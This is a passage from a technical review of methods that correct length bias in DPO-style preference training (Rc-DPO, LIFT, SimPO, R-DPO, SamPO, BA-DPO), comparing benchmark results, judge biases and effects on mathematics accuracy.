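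The DPO version, Rc-DPO, exchanges the roles of prompt and response in the usual derivation. The model now assigns probabilities to prompts given a response, and the partition function depends only on the response, so it cancels. Bayes' theorem then replaces π(x|y) with π(x, y)/π(y), and π(y) cancels too. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Rc}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta g_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta g_\theta(x^-,y_w)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta g_\theta(x^+,y_l)-\beta g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

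$$g_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)}=h_\theta(x,y)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

Training uses these comparisons together with the original pairs. Both sides of each comparison sum over the same number of response tokens, so this part of the loss does not have the length imbalance of ordinary DPO.

Because of the last term in g_θ, the model can satisfy the first comparison by making every prompt with a limit less likely, without learning anything about responses. Standard DPO code leaves out prompt tokens, which would remove the term, and the second comparison also pushes in the opposite direction. Reward models trained with this method needed both comparisons. With only the first, a reward model lowered its score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the response met it. With either comparison alone, accuracy at choosing the response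 that met a limit was 33–46%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Cai and colleagues also trained on OpenAssistant data. They compared Rc-DPO with DPO and with LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT that adds minimum lengths. The table gives average answer lengths in words on AlpacaEval prompts that state a maximum length, no limit or a minimum length. The stated limits average 180 words. The last column gives the share of prompts without a limit on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to its starting model's. Ties do not count as wins, so a share below 50% does not necessarily mean that training made the model worse.

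| Starting model | Training | Maximum | No limit | Minimum | Preferred, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | DPO | 544 | 517 | 681 | 33.5% |
| | LIFT-plus | 107 | 184 | 550 | 31.7% |
| | Rc-DPO | 177 | 208 | 319 | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | DPO | 137 | 261 | 250 | 28.4% |
| | LIFT-plus | 24 | 196 | 303 | 25.7% |
| | Rc-DPO | 108 | 228 | 263 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | DPO | 424 | 436 | 449 | 46.3% |
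| | LIFT-plus | 7 | 158 | 664 | 40.2% |
| | Rc-DPO | 119 | 202 | 430 | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | 150 | 248 | 279 | 42.5% |
| | LIFT-plus | 35 | 154 | 413 | 47.9% |
| | Rc-DPO | 90 | 205 | 280 | 64.3% |

Rc-DPO stayed within the maximum length stated in the prompt on 82% to 100% of prompts. LIFT-plus did so on 87% to 100%, but its answers were often too short to be useful. On Llama 3.1 8B Base, they averaged seven words and beat the starting model's answers on only 0.25% of prompts. The model had apparently learned simply to write less, a shortcut that LIFT's training pairs allow.

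Yuan and colleagues' LIFT-DPO models did not collapse this way, and averaged 140 to 161 words under the same limits. One likely reason is that they chose checkpoints by win rate on validation prompts with and without limits, and stopped training when that rate fell. The failure of LIFT-plus is therefore weak evidence against LIFT as they trained it.

Even with Rc-DPO, the two Instruct models used only 50–60% of the average allowance. Any shorter answer satisfies a maximum, so the model has no reason to use the available space unless the prompt gives a target length instead. *Controlled Diversity* (2025), which discusses DPO among other training methods, scores a response by the squared difference between its length and a target in the prompt. With a target of 180 words, responses of 140 and 220 words score the same, whereas a maximum of 180 rules out the 220-word response. *LARFT* (2026)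 also trains on exact word counts, but with reinforcement learning, so its reward depends on the length of the answers the model itself writes.

### Answers to prompts without a limit

In theory, a model can learn to obey length limits without changing its usual length. DPO's ideal solution for a prompt depends only on the rewards of responses to that prompt. LIFT keeps the original pairs, including any preference for length in their labels, and adds pairs for different prompts, so any effect on prompts without a limit must come from the parameters that all prompts share.

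The results for LIFT-DPO on the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 are mixed.

| Starting model | Words, DPO | Words, LIFT-DPO | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 211 | 220 | 13.1% | 15.4% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 218 | 242 | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 188 | 158 | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 308 | 285 | 26.3% | 26.5% |

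The Llama 3 models' answers became 7% and 16% shorter, while the Llama 2 models' answers became 4% and 11% longer. On MT-Bench without limits, LIFT-DPO lengthened Llama 2 70B Base's answers from 189 words to 275 and shortened the other three models' answers by 2% to 13%. Yuan and colleagues report no loss of performance on ordinary prompts, though the Llama 2 Chat model's length-controlled win rate fell by 2.8 points.

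This was not a hard test, because DPO had caused little verbosity. It increased the average answer length of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 303 words to 308 and reduced that of Llama 2 70B Chat from 296 to 218.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, DPO produced much longer answers from the Base models than from the Instruct models, and training with limits shortened the Base models' answers more. When the prompt gave no limit, Rc-DPO's answers were 54% and 60% shorter than DPO's for the two Base models, and 13% and 17% shorter for the two Instruct models. LIFT-plus shortened answers even more, by 25% to 64%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers less often than DPO's on three of the four models. GPT-4o was instructed to look for concision, which favours both methods over DPO. The paper doesn't report how long the models' answers were before DPO, so it is unclear how much of DPO's increase in length either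 method removed.

The shorter answers may come from the mix of training pairs rather than from the model learning to follow limits. In Yuan and colleagues' combined data, the shorter response wins 58% of the comparisons in which the lengths differ by at least ten words, so LIFT also changes the balance of lengths, much as filtering pairs does. This explanation does not apply to Rc-DPO. Its extra comparisons make the chosen response to the plain prompt more likely and the rejected one less likely, regardless of their lengths. This repeats the labellers' preferences, including any preference for length, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect shorter answers. The repetition could account for some of the gain in quality, but the cause is uncertain because Cai and colleagues ran their ablations only on reward models.

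Those reward models provide a more direct test. The researchers rewrote preference pairs so that the better response was longer in one version and shorter in the other. They measured how often each reward model preferred the better response when the prompt set no length limit, and how often it picked the response that met the limit when the prompt set one.

| Reward model trained on | Better response, no limit | Response that met the limit |
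|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 54–61% | 49–53% |
| Original pairs and variants of LIFT's pairs | 50–63% | 85–95% |
| Original pairs and response-conditioned comparisons | 70–73% | 85–93% |

The reward models trained only on the original pairs favoured long responses and could not apply a limit. Those trained on LIFT's pairs learned to apply limits but were hardly better at recognizing quality when no limit was given. Obeying a limit and ignoring length when there is no limit are therefore separate skills, at least for reward models, and response-conditioned training improved both. For DPO-trained models, the evidence supports LIFT more as a way for users to control length than as a way to correct verbosity.

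Other methods directly change how long a model's answers usually are. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) has a model write solutions under a token budget stated in the prompt, then uses them as the preferred answers in DPO pairs so that the model internalizes the budget and reasons more compactly. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) trains a model to write a token budget before it answers. If the user sets a limit, the system fills in that number instead. LIFT's pairs, by contrast, begin with the limit. SelfBudgeter trains with rewards rather than preference pairs, and a correct answer always gets at least as high a reward as a wrong one, however well the wrong one keeps to its budget.

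## Whether corrected models win on answer quality in chat tests

Most length corrections can shorten a model's answers in at least some setups. Measuring whether the answers also improve is harder, because the judges in chat tests respond to length as well as quality. The SimPO and SamPO papers of 2024 and the BA-DPO paper of September 2026 compare models trained with several corrections on the same data. Their results differ on which corrections help.

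### SimPO and R-DPO against tuned DPO

Meng and colleagues trained nine methods in each of their four setups. The table gives the results for DPO and the two methods designed to correct for length. Lengths are in characters for AlpacaEval 2 and in tokens for Arena-Hard.

| Setup | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length | Arena-Hard win rate | Arena-Hard length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
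| Mistral-Base | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 1,477 | 10.4% | 628 |
| | R-DPO | 17.4% | 12.8% | 1,335 | 9.9% | 528 |
| | SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 1,868 | 16.6% | 699 |
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 | 16.3% | 518 |
| | R-DPO | 27.3% | 24.5% | 1,784 | 16.1% | 495 |
| | SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 | 21.0% | 539 |
| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 1,585 | 15.9% | 563 |
| | R-DPO | 17.6% | 14.4% | 1,529 | 17.2% | 527 |
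| | SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 1,795 | 23.4% | 704 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 1,883 | 32.6% | 528 |
| | R-DPO | 41.1% | 37.8% | 1,854 | 33.1% | 522 |
| | SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 1,825 | 33.8% | 504 |

In four comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, R-DPO's answers were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's, and its length-controlled win rate differed from DPO's by between −0.6 and +2.3 points. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points for a single raw win rate. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their win rates has a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 2.0 points, so none of the four differences is clearly more than chance. R-DPO might have done better with a milder length penalty, since Meng and colleagues only tried α values of 0.05 or more.

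SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on the length-controlled win rate, a lead of more than two standard deviations in every setup. But in three of the four setups its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's, so its lead there depends on the statistical adjustment for length being right. Llama-3-Instruct was the only setup where SimPO wrote shorter answers than DPO and also scored higher on every measure. Its lead there was 2.6 points before the length adjustment, and the two methods' confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlapped.

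Results in the same experiment also depended on the benchmark. CPO, which sums log-probabilities without a reference model, wrote answers about 50% longer than SimPO's on Mistral-Instruct. It beat SimPO by 22.6% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which had no length control, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 23.8%.

When a stronger reward model chose the preferred answers, the gap between methods narrowed. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct then had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, whether trained with DPO or SimPO. DPO's answers averaged 2,000 characters and SimPO's 1,777. The length-controlled win rate was 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO, so SimPO's advantage over DPO came entirely from the adjustment for length. R-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 48.0%, with answers averaging 1,933 characters.

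Meng and colleagues tuned every method thoroughly, but they tried more settings for some than for others. Every method was tested at four learning rates. DPO also had three values of β, for up to 12 settings. SimPO had two values of β and six of γ, for up to 48, and R-DPO also had up to 48. The larger searches have an advantage because the best of 48 runs benefits more from luck than the best of 12.

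SimPO also has some support from human votes. In September 2024, SimPO training moved Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, the highest rank of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. However, this comparison doesn't include a version trained with DPO.

### A second evaluation of the same models

Meng and colleagues released their trained models, so others could retest them. *ConfPO* (2025), a paper on training only on selected tokens, evaluated the released DPO and R-DPO models and retrained SimPO with the original settings. The table compares the length-controlled win rates.

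| Setup | DPO, original | DPO, *ConfPO* | R-DPO, original | R-DPO, *ConfPO* | SimPO, original | SimPO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 18.1% | 17.4% | 21.2% | 21.5% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 36.1% | 27.3% | 32.2% | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 25.4% | 17.6% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 43.8% | 41.1% | 46.2% | 44.7% | 48.8% |

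SimPO still came first in all four setups, but its lead over DPO shrank to 0.9 points on Mistral-Instruct and 1.6 points on Llama-3-Base. In the other two setups, it led by 9.0 and 5.0 points. R-DPO beat DPO by two to three points in two setups and trailed it by three to four points in the other two.

The DPO models' scores rose by 3.0 to 9.3 points even though the models had not changed. The cause could be a different version of the judge or different sampling settings. The size of the rise differed between methods, so it could affect their ranking. A lead of four or five points in a single evaluation is therefore weaker evidence than the published standard deviations suggest.

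### The rerun in the SamPO paper

Lu and colleagues compared the methods on Tulu 2 13B SFT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using UltraFeedback's existing responses. They list R-DPO as "Length-normed DPO", but the method they ran adds a length penalty with α = 0.01 and doesn't divide by length.

| Starting model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
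| Tulu 2 13B SFT | None | 10.0% | 5.1% | 262 |
| | DPO | 15.0% | 10.7% | 372 |
| | R-DPO | 13.4% | 7.5% | 250 |
| | SimPO | 7.8% | 5.2% | 336 |
| | SamPO | 17.6% | 11.8% | 339 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 22.9% | 22.6% | 421 |
| | DPO | 23.2% | 23.3% | 422 |
| | R-DPO | 27.4% | 24.0% | 377 |
| | SimPO | 31.3% | 26.8% | 375 |
| | SamPO | 32.0% | 29.0% | 375 |

On Tulu 2, SimPO's score was about half of DPO's and lower than the starting model's. On Llama 3, SimPO and SamPO both beat DPO by more than eight points on length-controlled win rate, with answers 11% shorter. Their raw win rates were also higher, so a judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain their lead.

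The result on Tulu 2 probably reflects the settings more than SimPO itself. Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same for all methods, and they ran SimPO on Tulu 2 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a target margin of 0.3. For models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues had chosen a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a margin of 1.6 for Mistral, and 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.0 for Llama. Lu and colleagues also tested the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that Meng and colleagues had released. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.4% with 387 tokens per answer, 12 points above Lu and colleagues' own SimPO run. The released model had been trained with different settings and on pairs of its own answers.

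DPO was a weak baseline on Llama 3, improving the length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues also ran DPO on this model with UltraFeedback and β = 0.1, and measured a rate of 40.2%.

SamPO's results can depend heavily on β. After one epoch on Llama 3, its length-controlled win rate was 33.1% at β = 0.01, with 317 tokens per answer, and 26.7% at β = 0.5, with 424 tokens. DPO was tested only at β = 0.1 in this comparison.

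Two runs in the paper, both with β = 0.1, produced answers of nearly equal average length, at 420 tokens for SamPO after one epoch and 422 for DPO after three. SamPO had the higher win rate, both length-controlled (29.1% to 23.2%) and raw (27.9% to 23.3%). Answer length cannot explain that lead, but the difference in training time might.

### When a judge prefers answers that are too short

Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on HH and on the TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the supervised model.

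| Method | HH win rate | HH tokens | TL;DR win rate | TL;DR tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| R-DPO | 69.0% | 246 | 58.1% | 47 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |

SimPO's answers on HH averaged only 15 tokens, yet they won more often than DPO's. In one example, the preferred response in the dataset offers to send some links, and SimPO's answer is just "Sure!". Lu and colleagues consider such answers too simple to be informative and suspect that GPT-4 favoured them because it was forced to pick a winner. On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries were also the shortest, and some were ungrammatical. They lost two times out of three.

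A judge can therefore wrongly favor short answers, just as it can wrongly favor long ones. A higher win rate is stronger evidence of better quality when the model's answers get shorter than when they get longer, but someone still has to read the answers to check that they are better.

DPO with a supervised term, which does not correct for length, had the best result on HH. It did worse than standard DPO on TL;DR, so its success may be specific to HH.

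### Human ratings of a 72-billion-parameter model

The SamPO paper also includes a human evaluation, which avoids the biases of a language-model judge. Lu and colleagues trained an already fine-tuned version of Qwen1.5 72B for one epoch on about 480,000 preference examples. A team of 30 annotators rated each answer as acceptable or incorrect in three areas, with 500 to 1,000 test prompts per area.

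| Model | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 81.3% | 69.5% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| DPO | 85.3% | 73.3% | 57.4% | 72.0% |
| SamPO | 87.5% | 83.6% | 63.6% | 78.2% |

With this many prompts, the ten-point lead in logical reasoning is far too large to be sampling error. The six-point lead in role-play is probably not chance either, but the two-point lead in reading comprehension could be.

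This is good evidence that the SamPO model gave more acceptable answers than the DPO model, especially on problems with a right answer, but it doesn't show that removing a length bias was the reason. The paper reports neither the lengths of these models' answers nor how DPO was tuned. People may also be biased about length, although judging an answer as acceptable or incorrect probably leaves less room for that bias than choosing between two answers.

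### BA-DPO's comparison on MultiPref

*BA-DPO* compares the corrections by training each method three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the averages. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, scores each answer. Its scores are comparable only within one model size. The BA-DPO rows are for the version with a single bias parameter for all annotators.

| Model size | Method | Tokens | Share of DPO's added length removed | Held-out gap | Judge's score |
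|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Reference model | 289 | – | – | −1.34 |
| | DPO | 385 | 0% | 0.126 | −0.66 |
| | R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.040 | −0.74 |
| | SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 | −0.76 |
| | BA-DPO | 341 | 45% | 0.019 | −0.66 |
| 8 billion | Reference model | 310 | – | – | 4.85 |
| | DPO | 378 | 0% | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| | R-DPO | 317 | 89% | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| | SamPO | 383 | −7% | 0.061 | 6.70 |
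| | BA-DPO | 344 | 50% | 0.034 | 6.10 |

R-DPO shortened answers the most at both model sizes. On a third model, Mistral 7B Instruct, DPO added 82 tokens and BA-DPO again removed about half of them.

At 8 billion parameters, the methods with longer answers also get higher scores from the judge, without exception. A straight line through the results for R-DPO and SamPO rises by 0.015 per token and passes within about 0.1 of the scores for DPO and BA-DPO. These scores don't show whether the judge preferred the longer answers because they were better or because they were longer. The researchers could strip Markdown formatting, another bias that the paper studies, from every answer before scoring, but no similar step removes length without also removing content.

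The scores contain some information about quality. At 8 billion parameters, R-DPO's answers were only 8 tokens longer than the reference model's but scored 0.88 higher, so preference training evidently improved them by the judge's standard without adding much text. At 0.5 billion parameters, R-DPO and BA-DPO scored about as well as DPO with answers that were 74 and 43 tokens shorter, respectively. But the 95% intervals there were as wide as ±0.38, so a moderate loss of quality could have gone undetected.

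### The held-out gap

The researchers therefore added a measure that needs no judge. They set aside some of the human votes before training and checked how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the response that the annotator had chosen. The held-out gap is the difference between two such accuracies:

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy when one response is at least 1.5 times as long}-\text{accuracy when the lengths are closer}$$

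When the lengths differ a lot, a model that has learned the annotators' preference for much longer responses will predict their votes better, so the gap will be positive. The gap will be negative for a model that has learned to favour short responses, because it will predict those votes worse.

The longer response won 73% of the votes on pairs with a large difference in length. Suppose a model favours the longer response in a share f of these pairs, and its choice is otherwise unrelated to the vote. Its accuracy is then

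$$0.73f+0.27(1-f)=0.27+0.46f$$

In a separate set of runs at 0.5 billion parameters, the paper reports these accuracies as 64% for DPO, 62% for SamPO, 53% for BA-DPO and 47% for R-DPO. By this rough calculation, DPO favoured the longer response in about 80% of the pairs, SamPO in 75%, BA-DPO in 56% and R-DPO in 43%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that R-DPO overcorrected and reversed the bias.

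On pairs with closer lengths, all four methods were about 52% accurate, barely above chance. At this size, the methods had learned little about what made one response better than another of similar length. DPO's better predictions on the remaining pairs came mostly from favouring the longer response. BA-DPO removed that preference, but there is no evidence from this measure that it learned more about quality.

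An unbiased model can also have a nonzero gap, so zero is not always the right target. Suppose the true reward of the better response is higher by 1 in every pair, the better response is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, and annotators add a bias of 1 towards the longer response whenever the lengths differ a lot. A model that always picks the better response then predicts 73% of votes on pairs of similar length, but only 69% on the others, because the annotators' bias makes their votes less predictable. Its gap is −0.04 although it has no preference for short answers. If longer responses are usually better, an unbiased model could have a positive gap. R-DPO's gap of −0.038 at 8 billion parameters is therefore weaker evidence of a reversed bias than its accuracy of 47% on the smaller model.

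The comparison could also have been fairer to R-DPO. The paper reports only two penalty strengths, α = 0.005 and the α = 0.02 that made the smaller model's answers collapse, and the gap is negative with both. DPO is R-DPO with α = 0. If the gap changes linearly between α = 0 and α = 0.005, it would reach zero at about α = 0.004 for both model sizes. R-DPO would then remove roughly 60% of DPO's added length, which is close to BA-DPO's result. BA-DPO still has the practical advantage of finding its correction during training.

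### Later comparisons with retuned baselines

Several other papers tune DPO and SimPO more evenly, and SimPO's advantage is less consistent in them.

The broad search by Ahrabian and colleagues covered SimPO as well as DPO and LN-DPO. At their best settings, the three methods' average reward-model scores were within 0.05 points of each other. In direct comparisons, SimPO's answers won on 51.1% of prompts and DPO's on 47.5%. SimPO, like LN-DPO, had a clearer advantage over DPO when results were averaged across all settings, so it may be easier to tune.

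*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested SimPO on Tülu 3 8B SFT with a grid of two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four combinations of β and γ. SimPO scored 28.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1 for DPO on the same kind of data. The preference pairs came from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. In pairs from such weak models, the chosen responses are generally shorter than the rejected ones, so SimPO's averaging over tokens may have had less length bias to correct.

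Results also depend on when training stops and on the value of β. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measured length-controlled win rates against the supervised model, using two judges. SimPO's win rate peaked early at about 37% and then fell to between 5% and 20%. DPO reached 64.5% on Llama 3 8B with β = 0.01, but its results varied greatly with β. A comparison that fixes the number of epochs or β in advance can therefore favour either method.

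In June 2026, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compared DPO with SimPO on two instruct models. Lengths are again AlpacaEval 2 averages.

| Starting model | Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 39.5% | 41.8% | 1,909 |
| | SimPO | 37.7% | 44.0% | 1,763 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | DPO | 70.4% | 66.9% | 1,900 |
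| | SimPO | 66.1% | 73.1% | 1,754 |

SimPO's answers were 8% shorter than DPO's on both models. The judge preferred DPO's answers more often, but SimPO leads once the win rate is adjusted for length. On Gemma, DPO leads by 4.3 points on the raw win rate, while SimPO leads by 6.2 points on the length-controlled rate. Whether SimPO wrote better answers here depends entirely on how far one trusts the regression that adjusts for length.

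*AdaDPO* (2026) tests a DPO variant that balances the updates for the two responses in each preference pair. For each method, it reports the best of 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 48.3%, and wrote shorter answers than DPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 42.9% and AdaDPO 41.5%, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Their answers there were nearly equal in length, at 525 tokens for DPO and 530 for AdaDPO. A gain on one benchmark with one kind of length control may therefore not carry over to another.

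Repeated training runs are still rare in chat comparisons. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) ran 20 DPO variants with five seeds each, but tested them on school mathematics. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO on that test, and it did worse.

### How to tell better answers from shorter ones

A convincing test would compare answers of the same length, include a measure that doesn't rely on a language-model judge, tune every method equally, and repeat the training with several seeds. None of the three main comparisons does all of this.

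| Study | Treatment of length | Measure without a language-model judge | Tuning | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Statistical adjustment | Chatbot Arena votes, but not for DPO | Each method, with fewer options for DPO | One result per setup |
| Lu and colleagues | Statistical adjustment | Human ratings, without lengths | Mostly shared settings | Three for iterative SamPO only |
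| *BA-DPO* | Average length reported beside the score | Held-out gap | Mostly shared settings | Three |

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what a judge responds to into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which does depend on length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length influenced verdicts through information mass. The paper therefore proposes AdapAlpaca, a test that compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length range. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, it does not have to estimate what the verdict would have been at equal lengths.

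Comparing answers of matched length shows whether an answer is good for its length, but not whether that length suits the question. A model that answers a complex question in two excellent sentences could beat every two-sentence reference without giving the user the explanation they needed. Evaluations would therefore also need to test whether the shorter answers are complete.

The two existing results closest to a matched test both favour the corrected model. Park and colleagues found that R-DPO outperformed DPO at similar average lengths, and a SamPO run on Llama 3 outperformed a DPO run, with responses averaging 420 and 422 tokens respectively. But the R-DPO models also had a smaller β, the SamPO run was shorter, and responses with equal average lengths can still differ greatly in length on individual prompts.

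## What length corrections cost in accuracy, content and other biases

A judge comparing chat responses may miss a wrong sum, an omitted step or unwarranted confidence. A length correction can therefore raise a model's win rate while making the model worse at some tasks. Tests with known answers detect part of this damage, but researchers have to track features of the responses other than length to find the rest.

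### Accuracy tests

Lu and colleagues tested their UltraFeedback-trained models on five accuracy benchmarks. GSM8K and IFEval require the model to write out an answer. PIQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice, and the table gives the average of those three. All scores are percentages.

| Starting model | Method | GSM8K | IFEval | Multiple choice | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B SFT | None | 40.6 | 37.2 | 56.9 | 49.7 |
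| | DPO | 43.4 | 43.2 | 59.1 | 52.8 |
| | R-DPO | 40.7 | 45.8 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| | SimPO | 29.6 | 47.2 | 58.6 | 50.5 |
| | SamPO | 41.6 | 45.3 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 75.1 | 49.4 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| | DPO | 75.6 | 51.8 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| | R-DPO | 76.1 | 46.8 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| | SimPO | 75.1 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| | SamPO | 76.6 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 64.2 |

On Tulu 2, SimPO scored 14 points below DPO on GSM8K and 11 points below the starting model. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, which gives the difference between two models a standard error of about two points, so this drop is too large to be due to chance. This SimPO model had the best IFEval score and lost almost nothing on the multiple-choice tests. Its average over all five tests was only 2.3 points below DPO's, which greatly understates the loss on GSM8K. On Llama 3, SimPO left the GSM8K score unchanged.

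Compared with DPO, R-DPO lowered the average score by 0.2 points on Tulu 2 and 0.9 on Llama 3, while SamPO raised it by 0.2 and 1.4. R-DPO's largest loss was five points on IFEval with Llama 3. IFEval includes instructions such as writing more than 400 words, which a model trained to be brief may fail to follow, but the paper doesn't break the score down by instruction.

Meng and colleagues also measured GSM8K accuracy in their four setups. The table adds CPO, whose loss includes a supervised term, for comparison.

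| Setup | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | CPO | SimPO's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 18.1 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 43.9 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 10⁻⁶ |

Ordinary DPO lost between 6 and 19 points in three of the four setups, so length correction cannot be the main cause of the decline. R-DPO scored about three points lower than DPO on average. SimPO scored five and seven points lower than DPO in two setups and slightly higher in the other two.

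The other tests show little harm. With SimPO, MMLU scores fell by at most 1.4 points, and TruthfulQA scores rose by 2 to 14 points. SimPO's average over all six tests in that evaluation ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 0.1 points above it.

Results from the 2026 studies are also mixed. SimPO did worse than DPO on school mathematics in the comparison of 20 variants. In the N-DPO study, SimPO lowered average accuracy on two models and raised it on a third.

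### Why mathematics scores fall

The measured loss depends partly on how researchers run the test. Lu and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt and found that the released SimPO version of Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 72.9% on GSM8K, two points below the starting model. Meng and colleagues used five examples and measured an 18-point drop for what appears to be the same model. They suggest that a mismatched chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, may contribute. Scoring rules can also matter, because a correct solution in the wrong format fails a strict exact-match test.

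The learning rate is the best-supported explanation for SimPO's losses. In Meng and colleagues' table, SimPO lost 5 to 6 points at the two lowest rates and 15 to 18 at the two highest. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, it lost nothing on Llama 3 at 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 11 points on Tulu 2 at 10⁻⁶. These comparisons involve different models, but they agree with the earlier Llama 3 series, in which only the learning rate changed.

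SimPO seems to work less well than DPO at a high learning rate. On Tulu 2, three epochs of DPO at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised the GSM8K score by three points, while a single epoch of SimPO at the same rate lowered it by 11.

SimPO's lack of a KL term may contribute to this sensitivity, but DPO, which has a reference model, lost as many points as SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct. Like SimPO, CPO has no reference model, yet it never lost more than two points. Its supervised term may have helped by raising the likelihood of the chosen responses. Meng and colleagues explain ORPO's results the same way, although ORPO lost about four points in both Instruct setups. A supervised term does not always work, since RRHF also has one and scored only 4.8% on Mistral-Base.

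Another possible cause is likelihood displacement. In mathematics, changing a single token can make a correct solution wrong, as when "2 + 2 = 4" becomes "2 + 2 = 5". The chosen and rejected solutions may therefore share nearly all their steps, and a loss that makes both solutions less likely also makes the correct steps they share less likely.

Some length corrections could make this worse, as a short calculation that is not in either paper shows. Suppose two responses begin with the same tokens. In DPO, the gradients of these shared tokens cancel exactly, because the loss raises and lowers the same probabilities by the same amount. In SimPO, each shared token keeps the coefficient

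$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

before the pair's weight. With β = 2.5, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200, this is −0.0042, while each later token of the chosen response has a coefficient of +0.0083. Training therefore lowers the probability of the shared opening, even though it belongs to the better answer. If the chosen response is shorter, the sign reverses.

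Length-normalized DPO and, on average, SamPO have the same problem because they weight the shared tokens differently in the two responses. In R-DPO and LD-DPO, the shared tokens still cancel. The effect is probably small on UltraFeedback, where different models wrote most of the responses, but it could matter for pairs of step-by-step solutions.

The developers of Olmo 3 saw mathematics scores fall when they limited length differences in chat pairs. A length correction might also teach a model to skip reasoning steps, but the chat results from Lu and colleagues and Meng and colleagues do not support this explanation, and neither group reports the length of the GSM8K solutions. On Tulu 2, SimPO did worse at mathematics than the starting model, although its chat answers were longer (336 tokens against 262). On Llama-3-Instruct, R-DPO's GSM8K score was six points lower than DPO's, although its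 chat answers were less than 2% shorter.

### Answers that leave too much out

In Lu and colleagues' dialogue test on HH, SimPO's 15-token answers usually beat the supervised model's. In the "Sure!" example, the dataset's preferred response is "I'll give you the links." SimPO's reply omits the only specific information in that sentence. Neither response contains the links, so the judge had little content to compare.

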